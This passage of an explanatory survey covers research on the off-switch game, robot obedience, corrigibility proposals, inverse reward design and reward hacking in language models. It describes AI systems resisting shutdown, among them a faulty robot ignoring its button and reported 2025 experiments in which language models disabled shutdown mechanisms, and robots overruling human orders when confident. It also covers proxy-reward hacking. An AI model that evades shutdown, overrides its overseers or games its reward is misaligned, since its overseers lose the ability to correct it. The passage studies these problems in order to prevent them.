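The first term is the advantage of waiting over acting, which comes from the harm she prevents. The second is the advantage of waiting over switching off, which comes from the beneficial actions she allows.

Theorem 1 concerns a rational woman, who lets the robot go ahead when U is at least 0 and stops it otherwise. Since π(U) is 1 in the first case and 0 in the second, neither Uπ(U) nor −U(1 − π(U)) is ever negative. Both averages are therefore at least 0, and so is Δ. If the robot thinks that the action could turn out either good or bad, both averages are above 0 and waiting is strictly the best move. The woman stops only what would harm her, so a robot whose only aim is her welfare loses nothing by asking, even if it is 99%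 sure that she wants the coffee.

The argument works only if her decision depends on U. If lightning turned the robot off at random, waiting would be worth a fraction of E[U]. That is never more than the larger of E[U] and 0, so the robot would have no reason to stay exposed to interruption. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues pointed out that a model has the same defect if it treats the person as part of the environment, with a fixed chance of pressing the switch.

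### When the human makes mistakes

Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 otherwise. Acting yields 6 − 4 = 2 on average, and switching off yields 0. Waiting for a woman who never errs yields 0.6 × 10 = 6, so Δ is 4. Now let her give the wrong answer at a rate e. She approves a good action with probability 1 − e and a bad one with probability e, so waiting yields

0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 10 × e = 6 − 10e.

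This is more than 2 only when e is below 0.4, which is also the robot's chance of being wrong if it acts. If gains and losses are the same size, the robot should therefore defer exactly when she is less likely than it is to make a mistake. A robot 90% sure the action is good should stop deferring once her error rate passes 10%.

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) generalizes this calculation to any belief about U and to a human who may err at different rates on good and bad actions. The expected value of waiting is the probability that the action is good, times the chance that she approves a good action, times the average value of good actions, plus the corresponding product for bad actions that she approves by mistake. In a single round, no other detail of her psychology affects this value.

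In the limiting case, the robot knows U exactly. If U is positive, its best alternative to asking is to act, so Δ = π(U)U − U = −U(1 − π(U)). If U is negative, its best alternative is to switch off, so Δ = π(U)U. (The original paper swaps these two cases.) Neither expression can be above 0, and each equals 0 only if she is certain to answer correctly. A robot that is sure what she wants therefore never gains by asking her, and it prefers not to ask if there is any chance she will make a mistake.

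Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also studied a noisily rational woman, for whom

π(U) = 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)).

Here a larger β means more mistakes, the reverse of its meaning in the earlier formula for a noisily rational human. If the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², Theorem 2 gives

Δ = σ²E[π′(U)] − |μ|Pr(C).

π′(U) is the slope of her response, or how quickly her willingness to approve rises with U. C is the event that she overrules what the robot would have done by itself. The proof relies on an identity for normal distributions, E[Uπ(U)] = μE[π(U)] + σ²E[π′(U)]. Subtracting the larger of μ and 0 from this leaves the two terms of the theorem.

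The first term is the value of the information in her answer, which is large when the robot is very unsure and her answer follows U closely. The second is what the robot would lose if it were interrupted at random, as by lightning. The robot does better by waiting when the value of the information exceeds that loss.

The paper's example of the opposite case is a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car is nearly certain about what it should do, and the toddler's decisions depend very little on how well it is driving. Δ is therefore negative, and it would be irresponsible for the car to show the child an off switch.

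Making a robot less sure of what people want strengthens its incentive to wait, but beyond a certain point it also makes the robot less useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found this by simulating a designer who builds a robot for customers with unknown tastes. The robot receives a noisy signal of what its customer wants, and the designer can make it give that signal too little weight. The robot is most useful when its uncertainty matches the evidence. Excess uncertainty does more harm when there are more actions to choose from, because the robot still has to pick one to propose, and it picks badly if it disregards what it has learned about the customer.

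### From a switch to a stream of orders

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, extended the question to everyday orders. At each step a person orders an action, and the robot carries it out or does something else. The value of an action is a weighted sum of its features, such as the strength and temperature of a drink. The person knows the weights, and the robot has to infer them from the orders. To keep the analysis simple, the situation at each step does not depend on earlier steps. The paper tracks the robot's *obedience*, the probability that it follows an order, and its *autonomy advantage*, the extra reward it earns compared with always following orders.

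Milli and colleagues proved that the best robot acts on its average estimate of the weights and never does worse, in expectation, than a blindly obedient one. The two behave identically only if the woman never errs. A long series of orders is a more reliable guide to what she wants than her latest order, because her mistakes tend to cancel out. In the long run the robot follows an order only when it is the best one she could have given. The more erratic she is, the more the robot eventually gains by overruling her, though it also takes longer to learn what she wants.

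These results assume that the robot knows which features matter to her. The simulations used ten actions at each step, ten features, randomly drawn weights and features, and a noisily rational human with β = 2. The robot estimated the weights by maximum likelihood, choosing the set that made her past orders most probable. The researchers then gave it too few features or too many. When features were missing, it disobeyed more than it should have and could earn less than a blindly obedient robot. It obeyed more than a robot with the right list when irrelevant features were added, but still reached the greatest possible advantage eventually.

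This happens because the robot carries out an order only if some set of weights would make that action the best one. Suppose its model includes only the strength of drinks, and the woman can order any of ten. If she likes strong drinks, the strongest is best, and if she likes weak ones, the weakest is. No weight on strength makes any of the other eight the best choice, so when she orders a medium roast for its flavor, the robot treats the order as a mistake and brings her something else. With ten features and ten randomly generated actions, some set of weights would always justify her order. Irrelevant features give the robot more ways to explain her orders, and with enough orders it learns to give those features no weight.

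The same fact suggests a test for missing features. After a single order, a robot that uses maximum likelihood will follow the order if any weights could justify it. With the right features, it should therefore agree with nearly every order when it considers that order alone. In the proposed test, the robot obeys its first ten orders unconditionally and checks how many it would have followed had each been the first. If it would have followed nearly all of them, it starts to use its own judgment. Otherwise it keeps obeying for good. In simulation, this robot did better than one without the test when features were missing and equally well when none were. All the orders came from a program designed to be noisily rational, so the experiments don't show how well the test works with orders from people. Milli and colleagues concluded that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey,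 but that for now designers should err on the side of obedience.

### Errors the robot does not know about

Carey, whose work MIRI supported, objected that people need an off switch most when the designers have made a mistake that the robot cannot detect. In his example, θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and only the human knows which. A risky action is worth 2 − 52θ to her, and a safe one is worth 1. In 10% of cases, a programmer has typed a plus sign instead of a minus, so the robot values the risky action at 2 + 52θ. The robot is uncertain about θ, as the theory recommends, but certain of the formula. With the wrong sign, the risky action looks better whether θ is 0 or 1, so nothing the human says can change the robot's choice. In the 5% of cases where the sign is wrong and θ is 1, she loses 50 points. This lowers her average by 2.5 points, and she can never earn more than 2, so her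 expected score is negative.

Adding a shutdown button does not help, because the faulty robot ignores it for the same reason. A robot with a hard-coded rule to shut down on command does much better. The woman orders the safe action and then presses the button. A working robot earns her 1 point, and the faulty one earns 0 because it stops in time, for an average of 0.9. But if the faulty robot can reach its goal by a path on which the button is unavailable, it does so, and the average is negative again. A large reward for shutting down makes even the working robot shut down and achieve nothing.

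Theorem 1 does not cover these cases, because it assumes that the robot's beliefs about the human's reward are correct. Carey extended the criticism to the ten-order test. A robot that could not distinguish a good action from a bad one, and recorded both under the same name, would predict the woman's orders perfectly, pass the test and then perform the bad action every time. Carey wanted a small shutdown module, simple enough for engineers to verify. It would work even if the rest of the program were wrong, and the robot would have no incentive to remove it. He thought such a system could be described within the CIRL framework, but he did not construct one, and the robot that avoids its button shows why that is difficult.

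Adam Gleave later defended the original researchers in the discussion below *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, which he wrote with Rachel Freedman (Freedman and Gleave, 2022). He said that, as far as he knew, the researchers had never believed that CIRL solved the problem under Carey's assumptions, and that any method can fail if implemented wrongly. Both points are fair, but in making them he concedes the main one, that uncertainty about preferences protects people only against the errors that the designers thought to include in it.

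### A robot that has finished learning

MIRI raised a further objection, which it called the problem of *fully updated deference*. The robot defers because the woman knows something that it doesn't, but it could instead learn all it can from studying her and then act without her. In the example with stakes of ±10, a robot that is 60% sure it is right defers to a woman who errs almost 40% of the time. One that is 99% sure defers only if she errs less than 1% of the time. In the game described by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the woman's decision is the robot's only source of information. They had already noted that if there were other sources, the robot might disable its switch, learn from them and then decide. Milli and colleagues proved a similar result, that their robot ends up obeying only the orders it agrees with, and counted it as a benefit.

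Gleave accepted that a robot that has learned a person's preferences perfectly will do what she wants anyway. He was more worried about a robot that has become certain of something false. If it is convinced that she loves vanilla ice cream, asking for chocolate will not help, because the robot may attribute the request to a bias against admitting her plain tastes. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) gives a more extreme example, in which an AI plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humans' favorite color and is unsure only what that color is.

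MIRI's objection then becomes the same as Carey's. A robot can safely stop deferring if it considers every possibility and eventually settles on the true one. But a robot that leaves out the truth can become just as certain, and it cannot tell the difference from inside its own model. Considering a broader set of possibilities would reduce the danger, as the extra features did for Milli's robot, but in that experiment the researchers knew the true features and could make sure the larger set contained them.

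### Repeated rounds and the price of asking

Freedman and Gleave relaxed three other assumptions of the off-switch game one at a time and tried to fix the problem each change caused. The first assumption was that the game has only one round. Suppose it lasts for 100 rounds, and the woman responds to the robot's first proposal by telling it to shut off. The robot learns that the proposal was bad, but it has 99 rounds left to propose something better, so it does best to sit idle for one round and try again. Allowing her a third answer, "wait," fixes this. If she says "off" when she could have said "wait," the robot can infer that no other proposal is worth making.

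They next dropped the assumption that the human is rational. Over many rounds, the robot proposes whole plans, and people judge long plans badly. If the robot knows that she mistakenly says "off" 10% of the time, it may sometimes do better to ignore her. Their fix is for the robot to ask her only about small, simple actions. A commenter on the post doubted that small actions are always easy to judge, since nobody could tell whether an AI's internet message is safe to send by looking at its individual bits.

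Asking about every small action also takes up a lot of the woman's time, which the original game did not count. In the example with stakes of ±10, asking is worth 4 points to a robot that is 60% sure and only 0.1 to one that is 99% sure. If a question uses up more than 0.1 points' worth of her time, the second robot should act without asking. Freedman and Gleave thought that people might prefer this. A household robot that asked permission before picking up each mug would never do anything unwanted, but nobody would keep it. They suggested treating corrigibility as a matter of degree, since the robots that broke the strict definition in their examples mostly paused or looked for more information instead of going ahead with what the woman had rejected. Overman and Bayati (2025), in *The Oversight Game*, studied the repeated version with a penalty for asking, in which both sides learn through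 play when a question is worthwhile.

Even a small rate of error in the answers can make asking not worthwhile, just as a fee for asking can. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, adapts an example of Russell's in which an assistant may book a hotel for a woman named Alice. The assistant assigns equal probability to every value between −10 and 90 for what the booking is worth to her. Booking at once is worth 40 on average. Asking first is worth 40.5, since she approves nine times in ten and the bookings she approves are worth 45 on average. Neth points out that the assistant may mishear her. If it mistakes yes for no or no for yes more than about 1.2% of the time, booking without asking is worth more on average.

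Neth also makes a more general argument. The off-switch result resembles the theorem that free information never hurts, which applies to agents that maximize expected utility and are certain they will update their beliefs by Bayes' rule. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst case may rationally refuse information, because the information might mislead it. Exact updating is also too hard to compute in general, so a real machine can only approximate it and should expect occasional errors. The robot is therefore not guaranteed to always want to ask, though the argument does not show that situations in which it would refuse are common.

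### When each side knows something the other doesn't

In the original game, the woman knows everything that the robot knows and her own preferences besides. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, a paper from the center with Russell among its authors, dropped this assumption. In their main example, a user wants an assistant to delete some files. Her operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0 with equal probability, and only she knows which. The assistant has obtained a piece of code that is equally likely to be legacy code, made for version 1.0, or modern code, made for version 2.0. Only the assistant knows which kind it has. Running the code pays both of them as follows, and not running it pays 0:

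| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits for permission, the user learns nothing about the code from its waiting. With version 1.0 she faces an average payoff of −1 and says no, and with version 2.0 she faces an average of +2 and says yes, so the expected payoff is half of 2, or 1. The best policy is for the assistant to run legacy code immediately and wait only when it has modern code. Her knowledge matters more in that case, because modern code crashes the wrong system while legacy code does it little harm. The payoffs in the four cases are then 3, −1, 0 and 5, which average 7/4. The user therefore does better when the assistant bypasses her half the time, even though she is perfectly rational.

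Garber and colleagues proved that if one side knows everything relevant that the other knows, that side can make every decision without loss. The original game is one such case, with the human as the better-informed side. When each side knows something the other doesn't, giving the human more information can mean that the best assistant asks her less often. In a variant with versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, a user who sees only the first digit of her version number should always have the final say, which gives an average payoff of 1. If she can see the whole number, the average rises to 4/3, but the best assistant now runs one type of code without asking, because her extra information allows a more profitable division of labor. Letting the two exchange limited messages can also lead the assistant to ask less often.

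Both players receive the same payoff in this model, so the assistant's independence is good for the user. Garber and colleagues explained that it might still be a concern because a payoff function may leave out part of what people want, and an assistant that avoids shutdown to maximize that payoff could then do harm. They also left open how often such examples occur outside the model, so the file-deletion game gives no reason to think that assistants with private knowledge are generally dangerous. It does show that a rational user and a shared objective are not enough to make a machine always wait.

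### Proposals from 2025

Nayebi made deference a goal in its own right instead of deriving it from uncertainty. He first proved that no single reward function can meet all five of the 2015 requirements in every environment that contains an off action, an action that lets the machine rewrite its own reward, and catastrophes that the reward function mistakenly scores as good. The last condition is the kind of error that Carey described.

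Nayebi's alternative is a machine with five separate scores, in order of priority:

1. waiting for the human's decision;
2. keeping the off switch usable;
3. telling the truth;
4. avoiding irreversible side effects;
5. doing its task well.

The gaps between the weights are large enough that success at the task can never make up for a failure of deference. In a single round, Nayebi's machine always waits, regardless of what each side knows or how often the human errs. In the file-deletion game, it would earn 1 point instead of 7/4 if it could not communicate. But it can send messages, and if it truthfully told the user which kind of code it had, she could make the right choice in all four cases, for an average of 2. The remaining drawback is that the machine takes up her time by asking about everything.

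Nayebi's guarantee for many rounds is weak because it requires each safety margin to be larger than anything the later rounds could add or take away. With his weights α₁ > α₂ > … > α₅, the smallest margin is at most α₄, while his bound on the effect of later rounds is more than 8α₄γ/(1 − γ). The condition can therefore hold only if the discount factor γ is below 1/9, which means the machine gives very little weight to anything beyond its next move. Even then, the bound on the probability of a failure grows more than ninefold with each added round. The single-round theorem is unaffected, but the extension to long tasks, where shutdown matters most, covers almost no useful machine.

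Nayebi also proved that no program can determine, for every possible machine, whether that machine will ever break the rules, though checking a fixed number of steps is feasible. His approach still needs a way to produce the five scores. He acknowledged that the available tests of honesty and side effects work for conversations of about 4,000 tokens (word fragments) but not yet for agents that work for hours.

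Max Harms has proposed going further and training a machine to have corrigibility as its only goal. After interviewing him, Robert Wiblin summarized the idea by saying that a machine that also has another goal, such as curing cancer, will always have reasons to resist correction to protect that goal.

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, kept the center's idea that a machine should be uncertain about what people want, and added two things. First, they allowed for options that a person cannot rank. Someone choosing between two such options may choose differently the next day, and a robot that assumes she can always rank them will take this for irrationality and defer to her less. Second, like Nayebi, they gave shutdown instructions absolute priority, so that no amount of success at the task can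 justify evading one. They cite experiments by Schlatter and colleagues in which several language models of 2025, including GPT-5 and Grok 4, sometimes disabled a shutdown mechanism to finish their tasks. Most of the models resisted more when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt, which developers generally mean to take precedence over what users say. Benavoli and colleagues want a machine to shut down if the person says so and otherwise carry on. They warn that this simple rule is hard to learn from data about people's preferences, because whether a person prefers the machine on or off depends on what she has just told it to do.

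## 2017 to 2018: Treating a written reward function as evidence

Robot designers usually write a reward function, watch what the robot does and adjust the function until the robot behaves well. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) called the result a *proxy reward*, because it may differ from what the designer wants. They proposed that the robot treat the proxy as evidence about its goal rather than as the goal itself. *Inverse reward design* (IRD) is the problem of inferring the true reward from the proxy.

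A proxy is good evidence only about the situations in which the designer tested it. Hadfield-Menell illustrated this on AXRP (2021), a podcast about AI safety research, with the example of a company that makes tidying robots. The company fills a warehouse with mock living rooms, and its engineers adjust the reward function until the robot tidies all of them well. Customers' homes will contain things that were not in the warehouse, and the robot has reason to doubt the reward function's values for those things. This is an assistance game with two turns, in which the designer writes a reward function and the robot then acts somewhere she may not have foreseen.

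### From the proxy to the true reward

The method assumes that a reward is a weighted sum of features, such as the number of grass squares a robot crosses. Let v be the weights the designer wrote and w the weights that describe what she wants. Let φ(v) be the features the robot collects on average in the training environment M when it plans with v. By writing v, a designer who wants w gets a reward of w·φ(v) in training. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modeled her as noisily rational, so that she tends to write weights that lead to good behavior there:

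P(v | w, M) = exp(βw·φ(v)) / Z(w), where Z(w) = ∫ exp(βw·φ(u)) du.

A larger β means a more reliable designer, and the integral runs over all the weights u that she could have written. By Bayes' rule, the robot's belief about the true weights becomes

P(w | v, M) ∝ P(w) exp(βw·φ(v)) / Z(w).

The exponential in the numerator is large if the proxy works well for someone who wants w. Z(w) corrects for how well other proxies would have served her. Without it, the robot would favor any w that gives high rewards to everything. Z(w) is the hard part to compute, because there are infinitely many possible weights, and the robot has to solve a planning problem for each to find the behavior it produces.

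The paper tried two approximations. One replaces the integral with a sum over a random sample of weights u₁, u₂, …:

Z(w) ≈ exp(βw·φ(w)) + Σ exp(βw·φ(uᵢ)).

The robot plans once for each sampled uᵢ and reuses the results for every w. The extra first term is for a designer who writes exactly what she wants. It helps because the largest term often makes up most of a sum of exponentials. (The 2017 paper omits the exponential in this term. Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, his doctoral thesis, restores it.)

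The other approximation compares the robot's training behavior with every possible route through the environment instead of every possible reward function. This turns the problem into ordinary IRL. The robot works out how it would behave in training under the proxy, treats this behavior as if the designer had demonstrated it β times, and infers her reward from those demonstrations.

### An example with lava

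Suppose a robot in training can reach its target across six squares of dirt or three of grass. The designer writes a reward of 20 for the target, −1 per square of dirt and −3 per square of grass. The dirt path earns 14 and the grass path 11, so the robot takes the dirt path, as she wants. There is no lava in training, and she never thinks about it, so its weight stays at 0.

The robot considers two candidates for the true reward. Both match what she wrote about the target, dirt and grass, but one gives lava −10 and the other gives it +10. To keep the numbers small, let β be 1 and suppose she could have written only two reward functions, one that leads to the dirt path and one that leads to the grass. Under either candidate, the probability that she writes the first is

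e¹⁴/(e¹⁴ + e¹¹) ≈ 95%.

Since this is the same for both, her choice doesn't change the odds between them. If the robot started at 50% for each, it stays at 50%. The 0 she left for lava is not evidence, because any other number would have produced the same behavior in training.

Her number for grass did affect the robot's behavior. A third candidate that gives grass a reward of 0 makes the grass path worth 20, so the probability that she would write what she did falls to e¹⁴/(e¹⁴ + e²⁰), or about 0.25%. If the robot had started with all three candidates equally likely, it would end up assigning this one a probability of about 0.1%.

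The robot now goes to a new place. The short route to the target crosses two squares of dirt and one of lava, and the long route crosses eight squares of dirt.

| Route | If lava is −10 | If lava is +10 | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 8 | 28 | 18 | 8 |
| Long | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |

If a robot takes the proxy literally, it values the short route at 18 and drives over the lava. A robot that averages its two candidates does the same, because the average is also 18. Hadfield-Menell accepted this in the interview with AXRP, saying that as far as the robot knows, the lava could be a magic carpet. The robot's uncertainty changes its route only if it plans cautiously. A robot that picks the route with the better worst case takes the long one.

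This caution does not follow from the inference. A robot that maximized expected reward would be this cautious only if it already believed that unfamiliar things are more often terrible than wonderful. Hadfield-Menell defended worst-case planning as a way to build in that belief without spelling it out. Worst-case planning is reasonable for a robot near lava, but it offers no way to work out how cautious to be in a given situation.

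Worst-case planning also needs a common reference point. Hadfield-Menell's first attempt failed completely, and it took him a long time to find out why. Adding the same number to the value of every route does not change which one the designer prefers, so the inference cannot determine that number and sets it arbitrarily. Suppose it adds 30 to every route's value under the candidate with harmful lava. The short route is then worth 38 under that candidate and the long one 42. The worst case across all candidates is 28 for the short route and 12 for the long one, so the robot drives over the lava. The solution is to give some behavior, such as staying at the start, the same value under every candidate. The robot falls back on this behavior when everything else looks risky, so someone has to choose it in advance.

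### Lavaland

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method in Lavaland, a simulated grid of dirt, grass, lava and targets. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and in the test maps 5% of the squares were lava. The researchers measured the share of runs in which the robot entered lava. They compared a robot that planned directly with the proxy against robots that used IRD, with either approximation, and worst-case planning. There were four conditions:

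- In the side-effects condition, the robot had a feature for each terrain, including lava, but the training map contained no lava.
- In the reward-hacking condition, two sensors identified the terrain and always agreed in training. In the test, lava looked like a target to the sensor that the proxy relied on and like grass to the other.
- In the raw-observations condition, the robot had no feature for lava. Each square produced 50 numbers that varied with the terrain, and the designer fitted a linear reward to 1,000 examples of dirt, grass and targets.
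- In the classifier condition, a program trained to recognize only dirt, grass and targets first labeled each square, and the proxy assigned rewards to the labels.

The paper shows how often the robots entered lava in a bar chart but doesn't give the numbers. Robots using IRD reliably avoided lava in the first two conditions and did about as well with raw observations. In the reward-hacking condition, a reward based on either sensor would have produced the same training behavior, so the cautious robot went to a target that both sensors recognized.

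Every method did worse in the classifier condition. The literal robot did worse because the classifier was fairly likely to mistake at least one lava square for a target. IRD's task was harder because labeling is not a linear function of the raw numbers. It had to find a linear reward that reproduced the training behavior and also estimate the uncertainty in that reward.

These results are weaker evidence for the method than they may seem. The measure counted only lava, so a robot that never moved would have had a perfect score. The researchers also did not compare IRD with a simpler rule, such as avoiding any terrain that looks unfamiliar. They chose their planning settings in trial runs that used the features of the first two conditions, which probably made the results in those conditions look better. The best settings took the worst case separately for each square and used the robot's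 training behavior as the reference point.

### Asking about second-best choices

A finished reward function shows only which behavior the designer likes best in training. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this limit with a program that books flights. Alice wants cheap flights, but she would pay $5 to avoid a layover and $3 to avoid flying overnight. She adjusts the reward function until the program picks the best training flight, a nonstop one for $7, and doesn't notice that she forgot about overnight flights. The program later books an overnight flight. Inverse reward design cannot prevent this, because its only evidence is that the $7 flight was the best one in training.

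"Active Inverse Reward Design" (2018) proposes asking a user to choose between reward functions, including ones that lead to flights she would not normally want. One leads to an $8 daytime flight and the other to a $6 overnight flight. Her preference for the first shows that she dislikes flying overnight.

The program picks the question with the largest expected information gain:

H[answer] − E[H[answer | true reward]].

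H is entropy, a measure of unpredictability. Suppose two candidate reward functions are equally likely, and Alice would choose the first option 90% of the time under one and 10% under the other. Her answer is as unpredictable as a coin toss, which has 1 bit of entropy. If the program knew her true reward, the entropy of her answer would be only 0.47 bits, so the program learns 0.53 bits about her reward, on average, by asking. If she would choose at random under both candidates, her answer would be just as unpredictable, but the program would learn nothing about her reward from it.

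She answers some questions by picking from a short list of reward functions, and others by setting the weights of a few features while the program fixes the rest. Short lists also make the inference take less computation, because Z(w) becomes a sum over a few options. The program builds a list by repeatedly adding the most informative option, which worked as well in tests as searching through 10,000 random lists.

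Mindermann and colleagues tested the method on a choice among 100 flights, each with 20 features, and on a grid with 20 objects to approach or avoid. The program learned in one environment and planned in 100 new ones. Even randomly chosen short lists led to better plans than ordinary IRD after as few as five questions. Well-chosen questions improved the plans further and often identified the true reward exactly. The program could also learn a reward with hundreds of interactions between features from questions about only simple linear rewards.

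However, when it wrongly assumed that the true reward was also linear, it became confident of a wrong answer and planned badly. Gleave had the same worry about robots that stop deferring.

A simulated designer gave all the answers, and the program had exact information about how error-prone the designer was. The method also cannot solve the problem that Lavaland was built to illustrate. If a feature never appears in training, it has no effect on the behavior the designer judges, so no question about that behavior can reveal the feature's weight.

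### One reward function per environment

Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, used the same inference to make the designer's work easier. A reward function normally has to work in every training environment at once, and a change that fixes one often breaks another. They let the designer write a separate function vᵢ for each environment Mᵢ and had the robot combine them:

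P(w | v₁, …, v_N) ∝ P(w) × P(v₁ | w, M₁) × … × P(v_N | w, M_N).

This time real people designed the rewards. The researchers recruited 30 participants through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small tasks. Participants saw the route that a hidden true reward produced and tried to reproduce it by moving sliders that set the weights of different terrains. They did this in five grid environments, first one at a time and then all five together. Another 60 participants did the same for a simulated robot arm that had to move around a person, a vase and a table, but the researchers varied which method came first.

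Across both studies, separate design took 51.4% less time on average and led to 69.8% less regret in new environments. Participants rated it 84.6% higher for ease of use. To check that the gain did not come from the inference alone, Ratner and colleagues also applied the inference to the rewards people had designed for all five environments together. This improved those rewards on the grids, but separate design still did better in both studies.

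Three more studies, with 80 participants each, tested when the advantage holds. On average, separate design still saved 25.7% of the time and reduced regret by 43.6%. It worked best when each environment contained three or four of the five terrains. The methods did about equally well with only two terrains, because the tradeoffs were easy under either method, and with all five, because participants had to set every weight each time. The time saved was significant with five environments but not with three, seven or nine.

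The participants had an easier task than real designers because they could see the correct route and did not have to decide what the robot should do. The studies are good evidence that dividing the work helps people write better rewards. They do not test protection against unforeseen dangers, because the robot planned with the average of its belief rather than the worst case.

### Gold, colors and the cost of planning

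A robot that avoids everything unfamiliar also misses unfamiliar good things, such as the giant pot of gold in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example. They expected robots would have to ask the designer about such cases. In *Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design*, Liampas (2023) built a robot that keeps asking after deployment. It collects the new environments it meets into batches, asks about each batch and plans cautiously in the meantime.

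In one of Liampas's experiments, each batch introduced new features. The robot reached the best possible performance after about 40 updates of its belief, compared with 30 at most when it had all the features from the start. Before it had learned much, though, it often stayed in squares it considered safe and ignored its goal, a problem Liampas called "blindness to success." The human, again simulated, also had to answer each question separately for every environment in a batch. When Liampas tried using one answer for the whole batch, the robot never settled on a reward.

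Liampas's robot already had a term in its reward function for every feature it would meet, so it had to learn new weights but not new concepts. If a designer describes terrain only by its color, probably no weighted sum of red, green and blue expresses what she wants, and asking her more questions will not help. The raw-observations condition in Lavaland avoided this problem because the 50 numbers contained enough information to distinguish lava from other terrain. When the features are adequate but training gave no information about some of them, the robot needs evidence from elsewhere, and researchers at the center later looked for it in the state in which people had left the world.

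Consistent mistakes also mislead IRD, as in the earlier example of the mislabeled decaf. If designers always overlook some kind of harm, even in training, the robot will conclude that they don't mind it. IRD also requires solving many planning problems, which is manageable on a small grid but much less so for a system that learns its behavior through long, expensive training.

Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, raised a different concern about predictability. He finds his text editor, which does exactly what he types, much easier to reason about than Google, which guesses what he means. Hadfield-Menell replied that a complex AI system that follows its instructions literally is often "predictably bad." That is a reason one might give up some predictability, but a designer would still need to know what the robot will infer.

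### Proxy rewards for language models

Developers also train large language models on proxy rewards. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), these rewards come from human annotations, labels from other AI systems, or programs that check answers. Early in training, higher-scoring outputs are usually better. As training continues, the model moves toward outputs unlike those used to build the proxy, and superficial signs of quality come to dominate the score. This resembles the lava problem but is harder to notice because the model still looks good in evaluations.

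Work on language models has adopted this diagnosis more often than the inference method. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) cites IRD and also assumes that every proxy is imperfect. It proves that, within its theoretical framework, reward hacking is inevitable when a system uses a proxy to steer a finished model's answers. Its remedy, hedging, limits how strongly the system pursues the score but does not infer what else the designer might have meant. *The Alignment Auditor* (2025) is closer to IRD in method because it uses Bayesian inference to check and refine the objectives of language models. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) returns to small grids to study how these agents exploit their rewards.

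*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) also treats the true reward as unknown, but it assumes that, given the true reward, the proxy does not depend on the environment, and its model has no separate training environment. A robot in Lavaland needs to know about the training environment, because otherwise it has no reason to trust the reward value its designer gave grass more than the one she gave lava.

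## 2018 to 2019: Learning preferences from people who make mistakes

People's actions depend on what they want and how well they pursue it. Most of the center's early methods assumed that people are noisily rational, an assumption that doesn't account for consistent mistakes like the one with the mislabeled decaf. In 2018 and 2019, its researchers tried other assumptions, with mixed success.

### Why simplicity is not enough

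The clearest account of the difficulty came from outside the center. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed that a robot cannot infer people's preferences from their behavior, even if it has seen all of that behavior and chooses the simplest explanation. The paper appeared in 2018 at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Both men did the work at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and MIRI, with which Armstrong was also affiliated, helped fund it. Their ties to the center were informal. They thanked Russell and several of his colleagues, and Mindermann worked with researchers at the center on active inverse reward design.

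They describe a person by a reward function R and a *planner* p, which is any rule that turns a reward function into behavior. The planner contains all her skills, habits and biases. If her policy is π, the robot needs a pair for which p(R) = π. Such a pair exists for every possible R. Suppose a woman always takes coffee when she could have tea:

| What she wants | How she chooses | What the robot should serve |
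|---|---|---|
| Coffee | She takes what she likes best | Coffee |
| Tea | She takes what she likes least | Tea |
| Neither | She takes coffee whatever she wants | Either |

All three explanations predict her behavior perfectly in any situation she might meet, so the robot can't tell them apart by watching her for longer or in new situations. If it knew she was rational, it could settle most of the ambiguity by watching her in new situations.

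Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't rule out useless ones, because they can be almost as short as any explanation can be. Armstrong and Mindermann measured the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest program that describes it. Suppose the shortest program for the woman's policy takes 10,000 bits. A computer can reconstruct the policy from any correct pair by applying p to R, which might take another 50 bits, so no correct pair can be shorter than about 9,950 bits. But a programmer can turn the policy into a useless explanation by adding a line or two. One such explanation gives a reward of 1 to whatever she does and 0 to everything else. Another gives no rewards and has her act the same way regardless of reward.

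The same argument applies even if the robot has found the true planner and reward function. It can reverse the sign of the reward function and have the planner reverse it back, which leaves her predicted behavior the same and makes the program a few bits longer. The robot can therefore hardly use simplicity to tell what she wants from the exact opposite.

These results hold for any programming language in which such operations are short, including all the usual ones. Armstrong and Mindermann also argued, without proof, that the true explanation is much more complex than the useless ones. It would have to include, for example, how much an irrelevant number changes what people will pay, and why the effect is larger for chocolate than for wine. The problem of the reversed sign doesn't depend on this conjecture.

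The theorem rules out learning what people want only if the robot assumes nothing about them except that the explanation of their behavior is simple. Armstrong and Mindermann concluded that a robot needs "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want or what counts as reasonable behavior, and that it can't get these from observation alone. People seem to share some of these assumptions, since they often agree about who is being irrational. The center's papers differ mainly in their assumptions.

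### Learning how people plan

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to assume as little as possible. Their example is a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and still misses the deadline. If a robot assumes only random mistakes, it can't tell whether he underestimated the work, or overestimated it and wanted to finish even later. Assuming the wrong bias may be worse. A robot that assumes he overvalues short-term rewards might conclude that he enjoys writing late at night, and delete his draft so he can write it again.

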